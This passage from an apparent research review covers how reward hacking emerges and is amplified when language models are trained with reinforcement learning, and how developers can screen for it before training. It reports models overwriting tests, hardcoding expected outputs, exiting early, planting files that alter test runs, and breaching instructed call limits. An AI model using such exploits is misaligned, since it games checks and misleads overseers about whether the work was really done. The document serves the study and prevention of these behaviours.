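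In other experiments, hacking displaced correct answers. Wu and Tang trained a Phi model with access to the test function, then took that access away and tested it. It solved only 1.2% of the test problems, compared with 15.2% after the same training without access. Perfect reweighting can't cause this loss, because it never lowers the probability of a correct answer on any prompt. Real updates change weights that all problems share, so learning to hack on one problem can replace an honest solution on another.

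Wu and colleagues' own measurements also depart from perfect reweighting. The researchers use "expansion" for questions that only the trained model solved and "shrinkage" for those that only the starting model solved. Perfect reweighting never makes a correct answer less likely, so it allows no shrinkage beyond chance.

The trained model described earlier gained 48 questions and lost 175. It still solved 93% of the questions the starting model had solved, and 2% of the questions it solved were new. Chance alone would produce some gains and losses, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may solve it in one sample but not in the next. But if training had changed nothing, gains and losses should have been roughly equal.

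On one task, which asks for the total number of legs in a group of animals, training raised success on a single attempt from 4% to 28%. But with 1,024 attempts per question, the starting model solved 40% of the questions and the trained model only 30%. Training had made common successes more frequent but eliminated some rare ones. The same could happen to a rare shortcut, even one that the grader always accepts, so a very large screen might find a shortcut that training then eliminates.

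Wu and colleagues also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model and using the same data. They tested the models on Minerva, a set of technical problems, with 256 attempts at each question. After fine-tuning, the model solved 28 questions that the starting model had not, but failed 18 that the starting model had solved. After reinforcement learning, it gained 12 and lost 34. This fits *Countdown-Code*, where a few fine-tuning examples introduced a form of cheating and reinforcement learning made it dominant.

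This is fairly strong evidence that reinforcement learning rarely extends the set of questions a model can solve, but it is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because the measure counts the questions a model passes regardless of method. If the starting model solves a problem honestly and the trained model passes it with a trick, the question would still count as preserved. A shortcut that no starting model had ever produced could therefore spread through the whole test set without adding any questions to the expansion column.

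### Outside the sample, inside the support

One of Wu and colleagues' tasks shows how a behaviour can seem absent and still be within reach. The model has to colour a graph with 20 points so that no connected points share a colour. The table shows the share of questions that each model solved at least once:

| Attempts per question | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 88.1% |
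| 8 | 2.3% | 100% |
| 64 | 18.7% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 40.6% | 100% |
| 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |

The starting model could already solve nine out of ten questions when given 4,096 attempts at each. If each question is attempted only once, training seems to have created the skill from nothing, much as hacking appeared to come from nothing in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. Wu and colleagues count the remaining tenth of the questions as expansion, but a question with no successes in 4,096 attempts could still have a success rate of up to 0.07%. More attempts might have moved those questions into the preserved group.

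A shortcut that is missing from a screen's samples can still have a nonzero probability under the model. A developer needs to know whether the model produces it often enough for it to appear and earn reward in the planned run.

Some shortcuts may be so rare that they are effectively absent. EleutherAI describes an exploit that replaces part of a program's functionality with a mock version. Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20b showed some ability to find it only after fine-tuning on other exploits, even though the researchers had also asked the untuned models to look for exploits. Asking should make an exploit much more common, so finding none after asking is better evidence that a model lacks the skill than finding none with ordinary prompts. The strength of that evidence still depends on how many attempts the models made, which EleutherAI doesn't give.

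Training can also raise the rate of a shortcut that it never rewards. In *Steering RL Training*, the researchers used a perfect detector in one set of runs to remove every hack from the updates, but hacking still rose from about 0% to 0.9%. The detector removed only responses that overwrote the tests and gave a wrong solution. Responses that overwrote the tests but solved the problem stayed in, earned full reward and became more common. Overwriting tests then probably carried over to problems the model couldn't solve. When the researchers penalised hacks instead of removing them, the rate stayed at about zero.

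These hacks had zero exposure throughout the filtered runs, so a forecast based on exposure would have predicted no growth. A screen that also counted overwritten tests that accompanied correct solutions could have given some warning.

In *Countdown-Code*, cheating spread to tasks that were not part of training. The researchers gave the trained models ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, with up to three tests visible. Before training, 3% of the solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests were cheats, most obviously programs that returned the expected outputs directly. After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the arithmetic game, 38% were. A language model labelled the cheating, and its agreement with human labels was only moderate for some models, so the 3% may include mistakes, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain the whole rise.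 The game had never rewarded this kind of cheating, and a screen limited to ways of exploiting the game would not have measured it.

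## What experiments can separate detectable from trainable support?

Lyu and colleagues wrongly expected a fake system notice to win one of their runs. A screen detected this shortcut, but training did not amplify it, probably because its acceptance rate was low. But a flat curve alone fits at least seven explanations, and under some of them the shortcut could still grow in a different run. Each explanation has a matching test.

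| Why a detected shortcut might not grow | Test |
|---|---|
| The detector flags responses that are not shortcuts | Have people label a sample without seeing the detector's labels |
| The shortcut occurs too rarely | Seed it and keep the reward the same |
| The grader rejects it | Change the reward and keep the policy the same |
| It earns rewards but gains little advantage | Train on harder problems |
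| Another shortcut takes over | Block the leading shortcut |
| The run ends too soon | Extend training |
| The updates do not reinforce it reliably | Reward the shortcut alone, as a positive control |

Detector error is the easiest to check. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary responses, the measured propensity will be about 1% even for a shortcut that the policy never uses. Two people labelled 150 responses from Lyu and colleagues' runs without seeing the detectors' labels, and the detectors' labels matched theirs every time. The detectors also flagged none of 12,500 reference solutions, so their false-alarm rate on similar text is probably below 0.024%.

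### Raising the rate with the reward fixed

The seeding experiments described earlier tested whether junk answers were too rare to grow. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, ran a similar test with correct solutions. The task used two operations on a five-digit string. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit. Each problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both, and the model earned a reward only if every step was right.

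Qu fine-tuned three small models until they could do each operation separately almost without error. Qu also trained some copies on 100 or 300 worked examples of combined sequences. Every copy then went through the same 150 GRPO updates, with three random seeds. The table gives single-attempt success on new problems before and after reinforcement learning.

| Worked examples | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
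|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| 100 | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| 300 | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

In the two Qwen models, reinforcement learning achieved nothing until the worked examples raised the starting rate above zero. This is good evidence that rarity was the obstacle, although the examples may also have made the solutions easier to learn. Screens that test a model's skills separately can therefore mislead, because both Qwen models had every skill the task required, but reinforcement learning alone never taught them to combine those skills.

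Gemma learned the task even though it had solved none of the test problems in 9,600 attempts. Qu found that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about 0.005%, and 9,600 attempts at that rate would contain no successes 64% of the time. The six problems are a plausible source of the first rewards, but Qu looked for them only after seeing the result. Retraining without them would test this, because Gemma should stay at zero if they were the source.

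### Changing the reward with the policy fixed

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained the same 4-billion-parameter model under two rewards. In one task, an agent completes jobs using its own computing power and calls to an outside service. The instructions limit the number of calls, but the agent can get more work done by exceeding the limit. One reward counted only the work, and the other also subtracted a point for any breach. The extra work was real, so the shortcut was ignoring the limit.

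Before training, the model profited from a breach in 12.5% of 48 attempts. The rate rose to 70.8% after training on work alone and fell to zero after training with the penalty, though with 48 attempts the true rate after the penalty could still be as high as 6%. Both runs started from the same policy, so its initial propensity can't explain why one reward amplified the shortcut and the other suppressed it.

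Shen's experiments also show that stopping a run early can hide training's effect on a shortcut. In one set of runs, breaching the limit was profitable in only a quarter of the training tasks. At an early comparison point, the model profited from breaches in 9 of 48 attempts (18.8%), which is hard to distinguish from the starting model's 6 of 48 in the other comparison. After 128 updates, the rate was 97.9%.

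Extending a run is informative only if the learning rate is still high enough to change the model. It is uncertain whether this is true of the 800-step runs by Wong and colleagues.

A positive control checks that the set-up can amplify anything. A mistake in the reward code, for example, would keep every shortcut from becoming more frequent. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, a judge that accepted every unboxed answer served as this control. Exploitation began at step 150, which shows that their training could produce reward hacking within 300 steps. But the judge rewarded a very broad class of answers, so this result doesn't show that training could amplify each of the 14 planted shortcuts. That would require a separate control for each shortcut, with a reward that only that shortcut can earn.

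### A four-cell experiment

Changing one thing at a time can miss a shortcut that is held back by two obstacles. A factorial design avoids this by testing every combination of the changes. Suppose a screen finds a shortcut in 0.2% of rollouts. The grader accepts 30% of its occurrences and 25% of all other outputs, and the shortcut stays flat for 300 steps. One change is to raise its propensity to 2% by seeding. The other is to make the grader accept it every time. With 256 rollouts per step, the four combinations start as follows:

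| Propensity | Grader accepts 30% | Grader accepts 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.15 rewards per step, average advantage 0.12 | 0.5 rewards per step, average advantage 1.7 |
| 2% | 1.5 rewards per step, average advantage 0.12 | 5.1 rewards per step, average advantage 1.7 |

The unseeded policy should go through the same fine-tuning with no shortcut examples. Otherwise, any difference could come from the fine-tuning itself. Each explanation then predicts a different pattern:

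| Explanation | Seeding alone | Accepting grader alone | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few occurrences | Grows | Flat | Grows |
| Rejection or too little advantage | Flat | Grows | Grows |
| Both obstacles at once | Flat | Flat | Grows |
| Run too short, with either change enough to speed growth | Grows | Grows | Grows fastest |
| Updates do not reinforce the shortcut | Flat | Flat | Flat |

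If either change had been tested alone, the third row would have looked the same as the last. The second row still has two possible explanations, which harder problems can separate. If the grader accepts only 10% of other outputs on harder problems, a shortcut it accepts 30% of the time has an average advantage of about 0.67 instead of 0.12. A shortcut that the grader never accepts would gain nothing from the switch to harder problems.

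Competition from another shortcut could keep the tested shortcut's frequency flat in any of the cells, but the training logs would show the other shortcut rising. The researcher would then block that one and repeat the run, as Lyu and colleagues did. Detector error is harder to spot because it produces the same pattern as the first row. If the original hits were false alarms, seeding would introduce a shortcut that the policy had never used, so people need to read the flagged responses before the experiment starts.

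Experiments should also measure the outcome separately for each type of problem. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes models that learned which way of reasoning suited which kind of problem. When the training set contained more of one kind, the matching way of reasoning became more common overall. A shortcut could similarly double in frequency on the half of the problems where it works and disappear on the rest, which would leave its average frequency unchanged.

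### Repeated and unfinished runs

Chance affects onset, as Deng and colleagues found, so each cell needs several runs. If training amplifies a shortcut in half of all runs, two identical cells with one run each will give different results half the time. Three runs per cell are too few to reach significance at the usual 0.05 level. Even if training amplified the shortcut in all three runs of one cell and none of another, a Fisher exact test would give *p* = 0.10. With five runs per cell, the same all-or-none split gives *p* = 0.008.

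Averages over a few seeds can hide this kind of variation. Gemma's 47.6% is the mean of three runs, which might all have reached about half, or one might have learned the task completely while another learned nothing. If the task were a shortcut, these outcomes would pose very different risks. A seeded experiment also needs to repeat the fine-tuning, because five runs from one seeded policy can't show whether that policy was unusual.

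Some runs will end before onset. Suppose five runs last 300 steps, and three reach onset at steps 120, 180 and 240. Statisticians call the other two runs censored, because we know only that their onset would have come after step 300. Dropping them gives a mean onset of 180, and recording them as 300 gives 228. Both figures are too low. The median is 240 no matter how late the other two would have reached onset, and a plot of the share of runs that have not reached onset by each step uses all five correctly.

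A shortcut that takes over can prevent others from growing, so Lyu and colleagues treated each shortcut as censored once another took off in the same run. They found that a shortcut with 2.7 times the exposure was about ten times as likely to take off first at any given step. The 95% interval is wide, from 5 to 59 times, because the estimate is based on only 12 takeovers. Blocking the leading shortcut is a better test because it can show what the others would do without it, which this analysis can't.

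### Why record predictions before training?

Qu recommends fixing the thresholds and classifying each model before looking at the results of reinforcement learning. Without that step, a researcher can usually explain any result after the run. If a shortcut with high exposure does not become more frequent, the researcher can say that its advantage was too small. If training amplifies a shortcut that had no hits, the researcher can blame the sample size. Both explanations may be correct, but a theory that can explain every outcome afterwards does not help a developer decide whether to start training.

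The record should state the shortcut, the minimum rise that counts as growth, the length of the run and the conditions for excluding a policy. Lyu and colleagues replaced the unstable pair described earlier before any of their two-shortcut runs had finished. If they had replaced it after seeing the results, readers could not have known whether they had dropped a failed prediction.

### When comparisons are too easy

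Comparing many existing models takes less work than running such experiments, but the evidence is weaker. If larger models use a shortcut more often before training and also hack more afterwards, the higher starting rate may be the cause, but larger models may also learn faster or reproduce the shortcut more reliably. Adding more models does not separate these explanations if the same traits keep occurring together.

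AUROC (also called AUC), the usual measure of prediction, can hide the problem because it weights obvious comparisons as heavily as close ones. Suppose a test includes four shortcuts that training amplifies, four similar ones that it doesn't, and 100 that the grader almost never accepts. A score that ranks the 100 last but orders the other eight at random has an expected AUROC of 0.98, even though it is useless for deciding which of the eight to repair.

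EleutherAI's perfect score on its easy prediction task had this weakness. A better test would use negatives from the same policy, grader and training run, with similar starting rates, and report how often the score ranks the right shortcut first. Acceptance rate alone did poorly on that measure in Lyu and colleagues' runs, despite its high AUROC.

### A warning that appears during training

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (June 2026), Beigi, Jin and Huang tested whether a model learns to recognise flaws in its grader before it exploits them often. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with an incomplete set of tests. A program could pass by creating an object that claims to equal anything, by exiting early, or by adding a file that changes how the tests run. They identified these hacks with a complete set of tests that played no part in the reward.

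At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model the same collection of hacks. For each hack, they asked it whether the program solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The checkpoint's score was the share of hacks for which all three answers got at least 4.

The score passed 0.35 at about step 124. Sustained hacking, defined as hacking in at least 25% of responses at two evaluations in a row, began at about step 164. Beigi and colleagues grouped 200 checkpoints from before that point by their score and current hack rate. The table shows each group's average hack rate 20 steps later.

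| Current hack rate | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

The score therefore provided information beyond the visible hack rate. A checkpoint with a high score that rarely hacked went on to hack more than one with a low score that already hacked often.

However, the score rises during training, so checkpoints with high scores usually come later and are closer to onset. If most runs start hacking at around the same step, the step number alone could predict onset about as well. Comparing checkpoints at the same step, including some from runs that never hack, would show whether the score adds information beyond the step number. Checkpoints from one run also resemble each other, so 200 of them are much weaker evidence than 200 runs.

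Even if the warning is reliable, it comes too late to screen the starting policy, because by step 124 the model had completed about three quarters of the training that led to sustained hacking. A developer could use the score to decide when to stop a run, but not whether to start it. Beigi and colleagues did not test whether the score differs before training between policies that later hack and similar policies that don't, which a screen would require.

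The score also can't predict hacking without information about the reward. At about step 180, when the model hacked in 40% of responses, Beigi and colleagues copied it and trained the copies under different rewards. With the complete tests as the reward, hacking fell to 3%, but the score stayed near 0.73. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps. With random rewards, the score fell from 0.74 to about 0.15 within 70 steps and hacking stayed at 4% to 7%.

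The model could therefore recognise and explain an exploit while hardly ever using it. Comparing models suggests the same. Llama 3 8B Instruct finished with a score of 0.82 and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with 0.62, yet both hacked in 48% of responses. Copying a policy and changing only the reward is a good way to separate detectable from trainable support, and a developer could do this with the starting policy.

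### Does faithful reasoning predict what training will do?

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (April 2026) looked for a predictor of a different outcome, whether training improves performance on new problems. They trained Qwen and Llama models with very little data, with wrong labels, or with rewards based on the model's own outputs. They measured the diversity of the responses and whether the written steps support the final answer (reasoning faithfulness).

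When trained on only eight mathematics problems, a Llama model almost reached its maximum reward by step 55, while a Qwen model with extra training in mathematics took until step 302. By those steps, Llama's score on a standard mathematics test had risen by 10.8 percentage points and Qwen's by 29.7. Llama's responses were more diverse, but its reasoning supported its correct answers less often. Rahman and colleagues concluded that Llama was memorising answers, and that diversity is informative only among faithful responses.

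Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides faithfulness, so the researchers followed this comparison with a factorial experiment on a single Llama model. They trained one copy on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left the other unchanged. They then fine-tuned each on the same 43,500 problems, with either full reasoning or final solutions only. Fine-tuning on full reasoning made the later training more effective and the reasoning more faithful, and the extra mathematical text increased the benefit. Without full reasoning, the extra text helped only modestly, and only when many labels were wrong.

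This is stronger evidence than the comparison between families, but the fine-tuning changed more than faithfulness. The examples with full reasoning contained almost four times as many tokens and may have taught the model new methods. The experiment therefore gives clearer evidence that the type of fine-tuning matters than of why it matters.

These results have limited implications for shortcuts, because a model can score better on new problems without reward hacking less. A more relevant result comes from a Qwen model that was rewarded for agreeing with its own most common answer. It improved on science problems but collapsed after 500 steps, as it learned to give the same answer every time. However, the study did not measure how often the starting policy used a particular shortcut or test whether that rate predicted the collapse.

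Faithful reasoning may not protect against shortcuts. Late in training, the coding model in Beigi and colleagues' experiment sometimes wrote that its program did not solve the problem but would pass the tests. That reasoning fits what the model submitted, so a measure of consistency could rate it as faithful. EleutherAI's accidental exploits also followed ordinary reasoning. A developer who chose a starting policy for its faithful reasoning might therefore get shortcuts that are easier to notice, but not necessarily fewer.

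## How should a screening threshold be set?

A developer who has measured a shortcut's exposure still has to decide whether it is high enough to act on. Researchers use "threshold" for three different numbers, all of which appear in the work of Lyu and colleagues. The detection limit is the lowest rate that a sample will reliably reveal, which was about 0.075% for their 4,000 responses. The flagging level is the exposure at which a developer should act before training. In their main runs, this was 1.92 rewarded rollouts per step, or 0.75% of 256 rollouts. The amplification criterion is how much a shortcut's frequency must rise to count as growth, which they set at five percentage points.

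A clean screen means little unless its detection limit is below the flagging level. A screen of 100 responses could miss a shortcut with a rate of nearly 3%. If the grader always accepted that shortcut, it would earn almost eight rewards per step, four times the flagging level. Lowering the detection limit to the flagging level of 0.75% takes about 400 independent responses, and getting below it takes more.

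### What counts as amplification?

Published criteria differ by a factor of ten.

| Study | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | At least 5 points above the starting share at two evaluations in a row |
| EleutherAI | Above 10% at any checkpoint |
| Beigi and colleagues | At least 25% at two evaluations in a row |
| Deng and colleagues | At least 50% of rollouts in one training step |

The choice of what counts as amplification can change a screen's accuracy on the same data. Suppose a screen had flagged every word with a starting rate above 1% in Prime Intellect's forest stories. Of the five words that began below 50%, it would have flagged "midnight" and "forgotten" and cleared "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean". Training took all five past 10%, so under a 10% criterion the screen would have been right about two and missed three. Under a 50% criterion, clearing "Tuesday" would be correct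 because it stopped at 47.7%, and the screen would be right about three. The sixth word, "whisper", began at 84%, so a 50% criterion would count it as amplified even before training began. Measuring the rise from the starting rate avoids this.

A very low criterion picks up noise. Each evaluation by Lyu and colleagues covered 200 outputs, so a rise of 2.5 percentage points is five outputs. A shortcut with a steady rate of 2% would show a rise that large by chance in about 6% of evaluations, and each run had 30 evaluations. Requiring the rise to last for two evaluations makes such false positives less likely. The cut-off mattered little in their data. As they increased the required rise from 2.5 to 10 points, the number of amplified shortcuts in the runs with the first four judges fell from 12 to 9, and the AUC for exposure fell only from 0.983 to 0.974.

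The cut-off matters more when a shortcut grows slowly. Wang and colleagues dated each onset of hacking using 12 pairs of thresholds, one for the gap between the biased and unbiased scores and one for the shortcut's share of high-scoring responses. In one run on medical questions, the onset fell between steps 91 and 95 for every pair. For the rigid format on instruction-following tasks, it ranged from step 301 to step 443. If that run had ended at step 350, whether hacking was detected would have depended on the pair used.

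EleutherAI acknowledged that it chose its 10% threshold arbitrarily and tried no others. Only two exploit types in its exploit-trained model stayed below 10%, so a lower threshold might have left no negative cases within that model. A more useful threshold is the exploit frequency at which the developer would stop or discard the run. If the developer would discard a run at 5%, a screen that predicts whether an exploit will reach 50% is of little use.

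### Three ways to set the flagging level

None of the laboratory posts and studies described so far gives a threshold that an AI laboratory or safety institute uses to decide whether a training run may start. Some laboratories or institutes may use one internally or have published one elsewhere. Existing research suggests three possible rules for setting one.

The strictest rule flags any shortcut that appears in the samples. It follows from Prime Intellect's claim that rare shortcuts take longer to amplify but are not safe, and it assumes that training will eventually amplify whatever the policy produces. This rule tends to raise false alarms. If a developer had flagged every string that Lyu and colleagues planted in their 33 seeded main runs, only 14 of 462 flags would have been correct. This is partly because a string that takes over holds back the others in the same run, but only 12 of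 the 33 runs ended in exploitation at all.

This rule also gets stricter as the sample grows. The unmodified policy produced junk responses so rarely that a screen of 4,000 samples would usually miss them and a much larger screen would flag them, even though the risk from training is the same in both cases.

Another option is a cut-off fitted to past runs, such as 1.92, which assumes that the next run will resemble the earlier ones. The 1.92 level separated the earlier runs on hard problems well, but only eight of them fell below it, and eight runs without exploitation are compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%. The eight runs also shared starting policies, which makes them weaker evidence than independent runs. Because 1.92 is the lowest exposure at which training amplified a shortcut in those runs, adding more runs could only lower it.

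Sampling error also makes it uncertain whether a shortcut is above the cut-off. A shortcut that the grader always accepts would reach an exposure of 1.92 with about 30 occurrences in 4,000 responses, but the 95% interval for 30 occurrences corresponds to exposures from 1.3 to 2.7. A cautious developer would therefore compare the upper end of the interval with the cut-off.

EleutherAI suggested comparing the hack rate with the total number of responses in the planned run. Unlike a fixed cut-off, this budget accounts for the run's length. Lyu and colleagues used similar reasoning when they chose judges for their later tests, requiring each judge to accept at least one string on about 10% of problems. A string that made up 4% of responses would then earn roughly one reward per step, or 300 over the run. The policy had needed about that many before it began to exploit a judge built to accept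 every unboxed answer.

To apply the rule, the developer multiplies exposure by the planned number of steps, which gives the number of rewards the shortcut would earn if its rate never changed. On the line that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their onsets, takeoff comes at about 280 of these rewards, with a 90% window of roughly 150 to 525. In their six runs with two planted shortcuts, the winning shortcuts took off at 170 to 200. A cautious limit for the same recipe would be 150, which allows an exposure of 0.5 in a run of 300 steps but only 0.15 in a run of 1,000.

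A budget assumes that every reward changes the policy by the same amount and that the effects add up. On easy problems, some strings would have earned about 2,800 rewards at their starting rates, yet none became much more frequent. A budget can also overstate the danger in a very long run, because a rare shortcut may fade between rewards. The developer should therefore check whether the grader accepts the shortcut more often than the policy's other outputs, and repeat the check as training changes both rates.

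### Why a cut-off does not transfer

A threshold fitted to one training recipe can be badly wrong for another, as the forest stories showed. The table compares the lowest exposure that led to a takeoff in the mathematics runs with the frequency of the rarest word in those stories.

| | Mathematics problems | Forest stories |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Junk answer | "Tuesday" |
| Rewarded share of rollouts at the start | 0.75% | 0.16% |
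| Rollouts per step | 256 | 128 |
| Rewards per step at the start | 1.92 | 0.2 |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Model | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Reward | Judge accepts or rejects the answer | Bonus for including the word |

The 1.92 level would have cleared "Tuesday" with a wide margin, even though training amplified it.

The budget does not transfer either. Prime Intellect's criterion was half of all stories, much higher than a five-point rise, yet "copper", "ocean" and "midnight" reached it after only 18 to 36 starting-rate rewards. Their starting rates are uncertain, but the figures stay below 80 even at the upper ends of the intervals estimated earlier. In the mathematics runs with two planted shortcuts, the winning shortcuts needed at least twice as many.

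The hundredfold difference in learning rate is a plausible cause, since larger updates should let each reward change the policy more. But the reward, the model and the competing answers also differed, so the comparison shows that the level depends on the recipe without identifying which part matters. Learning rates are also hard to compare if one run updates all of a model's weights and another updates only a small added set. Repeating the forest stories at several learning rates, with everything else fixed, would test whether learning rate affects the level.

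A threshold may not carry over to another training run even when the obvious settings match, since simulations by Moya and colleagues show that policies with the same starting rates can respond differently to the same reward. A change in task difficulty can also make a threshold invalid for the same model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use software tools, found that even models with no exploits on its standard tasks exploited harder versions. Finding no exploits on easy prompts is therefore not enough to approve a training run on hard ones.

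### Finding shortcuts that the list omits

All three rules work only for shortcuts that the developer knows how to detect. One way to find others is fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many unusual inputs to see which ones it mishandles. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to graders for mathematics, programming and tool calls (structured requests that a model sends to other software).

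Ray's program takes tasks with known correct answers and generates responses that contain particular mistakes, such as giving two contradictory answers or printing the expected output instead of returning it. It sends each response to the grader and to a stricter reference version of the grader. Any response that the grader accepts and the reference version rejects is a candidate shortcut.

The deliberately flawed graders accepted 83% of the wrong mathematics answers, 87% of the wrong tool calls and 56% of the wrong programs. These figures depend on which mistakes Ray chose to generate, so a developer can't use them as acceptance rates for a policy's own errors. But fuzzing a grader with such mistakes can show which repairs to it matter. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the share of wrong mathematics answers accepted from 83% to 23%. Adding a check for contradictory answers changed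 nothing, and stricter numerical matching removed the grader's remaining errors.

Ray also tested Math-Verify, an open-source answer checker, which accepted 10 of the 60 responses that the stricter standard counted as wrong. All ten contained the right number but never marked it as the final answer. A checker built on SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, rejected all 60 and accepted all 40 correct responses. However, it failed to parse 24 of the 100 responses, compared with 10 for Math-Verify, so it might reject correct answers in formats that the test didn't include.

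A third tool, which checks structured data, accepted none of 80 bad tool calls because it couldn't parse any of them and so never checked their contents. Developers should count parsing failures separately from rejections so that these failures don't look like a perfect score.

Fuzzing tests the grader without measuring what the policy writes. Ray used prepared templates and did not train a language model, so the experiments can't show which flaws a real policy would exploit. The developer still has to search the policy's saved samples for each new candidate and calculate its exposure. Otherwise, the developer could spend weeks on repairs for shortcuts that the policy almost never produces.

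The search can also start from the policy, by having people or a trusted separate check label a sample of the responses the grader accepted. The labelling needs information from outside the grader. Moya and colleagues prove that even someone who knows a run contains hacks cannot be sure from the grader's verdicts which accepted responses are wrong.

Suppose the grader accepts 22% of the starting policy's responses, and reviewers check 400 of the accepted ones without finding an undeserved reward. By the rule of three, at most 0.75% of accepted responses are shortcuts. That is at most 0.165% of all responses, or 0.42 undeserved rewards per step with 256 rollouts. This limit covers every kind of shortcut the reviewers would recognise, including those nobody had listed. The reviewers will probably find some ordinary wrong answers among the accepted responses, and they should check whether several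 of these share a trick.

### A worked decision

Suppose a developer plans 300 steps of 256 rollouts each, with a language model as the grader and a recipe close to Lyu and colleagues'. The developer would discard the run if a shortcut rose by five points, and so adopts the cautious budget of 150 starting-rate rewards, or 0.5 per step.

A shortcut that is always accepted would use up that budget if it appeared in about 0.2% of responses, so the screen needs at least 1,500 independent responses. The developer samples 4,000, two for each of 2,000 training prompts. Even if the two responses to a prompt always agreed, the sample would be equivalent to 2,000 independent responses. A shortcut that never appeared in the sample could then earn at most about 115 rewards at its starting rate, which is within the budget.

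The screen finds 24 responses that claim to be correct without showing any work. The developer submits such responses for 200 problems to the grader, which accepts 120.

| Quantity | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity (24 of 4,000) | 0.6% | 0.38% to 0.89% |
| Acceptance rate (120 of 200) | 60% | 53% to 67% |
| Exposure (rewards per step) | 0.92 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Starting-rate rewards over 300 steps | 276 | 155 to 460 |

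The first two ranges are 95% intervals. The other two combine both low ends and both high ends, so they are wider than 95% intervals.

Two of the three rules flag this shortcut. The strictest rule flags it because it appeared in the sample. The fitted cut-off clears it because even the upper end of its exposure is below 1.92. The budget flags it because even the lower end exceeds 150. The grader accepts only 22% of the policy's outputs overall, which gives the shortcut an average advantage of about 0.9, so lack of advantage is not a reason to expect it to stay flat.

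The costs of the two possible errors can settle the disagreement. If *P* is the probability that training will amplify the shortcut, *M* the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of an unnecessary repair, acting is worthwhile when:

*P* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose that a spoiled run and its replacement would use 1,000 GPU-hours, and an unnecessary repair would use the equivalent of 100. The developer should make the repair if *P* is above 9%. The eight clean runs below the fitted cut-off are compatible with a rate of up to 31%, so they can't show that *P* is below 9%. Showing that would take about 32 independent runs, all without exploitation. Deng and colleagues penalised late forecasts of onset four times as heavily as early ones. The same ratio here would set the threshold at 20%, and eight clean runs can't show that *P* is below that either.

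A missed shortcut could do more harm than wasting computing time. A run full of hacks can look successful because its reward keeps rising, and the developer may build on the model before anyone notices. False alarms can also do harm that is easy to overlook, because the developer may respond by adopting a stricter grader that rejects correct answers or by removing useful problems. But repairs don't always reduce performance. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, simple changes to the environment cut hacking from about 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success.

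In this example, the developer adds a rule that rejects answers that show no work, then checks that the grader still accepts a few hundred correct answers. If the grader now rejects all 200 earlier submissions, the shortcut's acceptance rate is at most 1.5%. Its exposure is then below 0.04, or about ten rewards over the whole run. The developer can reuse the policy's samples to recalculate the ranking. If the remaining shortcuts fit the budget and the audit finds no new ones, the developer can start training and keep monitoring it.

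If there is no easy repair, the developer can run a small pilot to test whether the recipe amplifies the shortcut. The developer could seed the shortcut to five times its natural rate. The fitted line then predicts onset at about step 58, with a 90% window that ends near step 110, so the pilot would need only about a third of the planned steps. Without seeding, a 110-step pilot would reveal little, because the line predicts onset at around step 300.

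If the shortcut takes off in the pilot, the developer knows the recipe can amplify it and should not start the full run without a repair. A flat result is harder to interpret. Three flat pilots would cost about as much as the full run and would still be compatible with a 63% chance of takeoff at the seeded rate. The chance at the natural rate should be lower, but three pilots can't show that it is below 9%.
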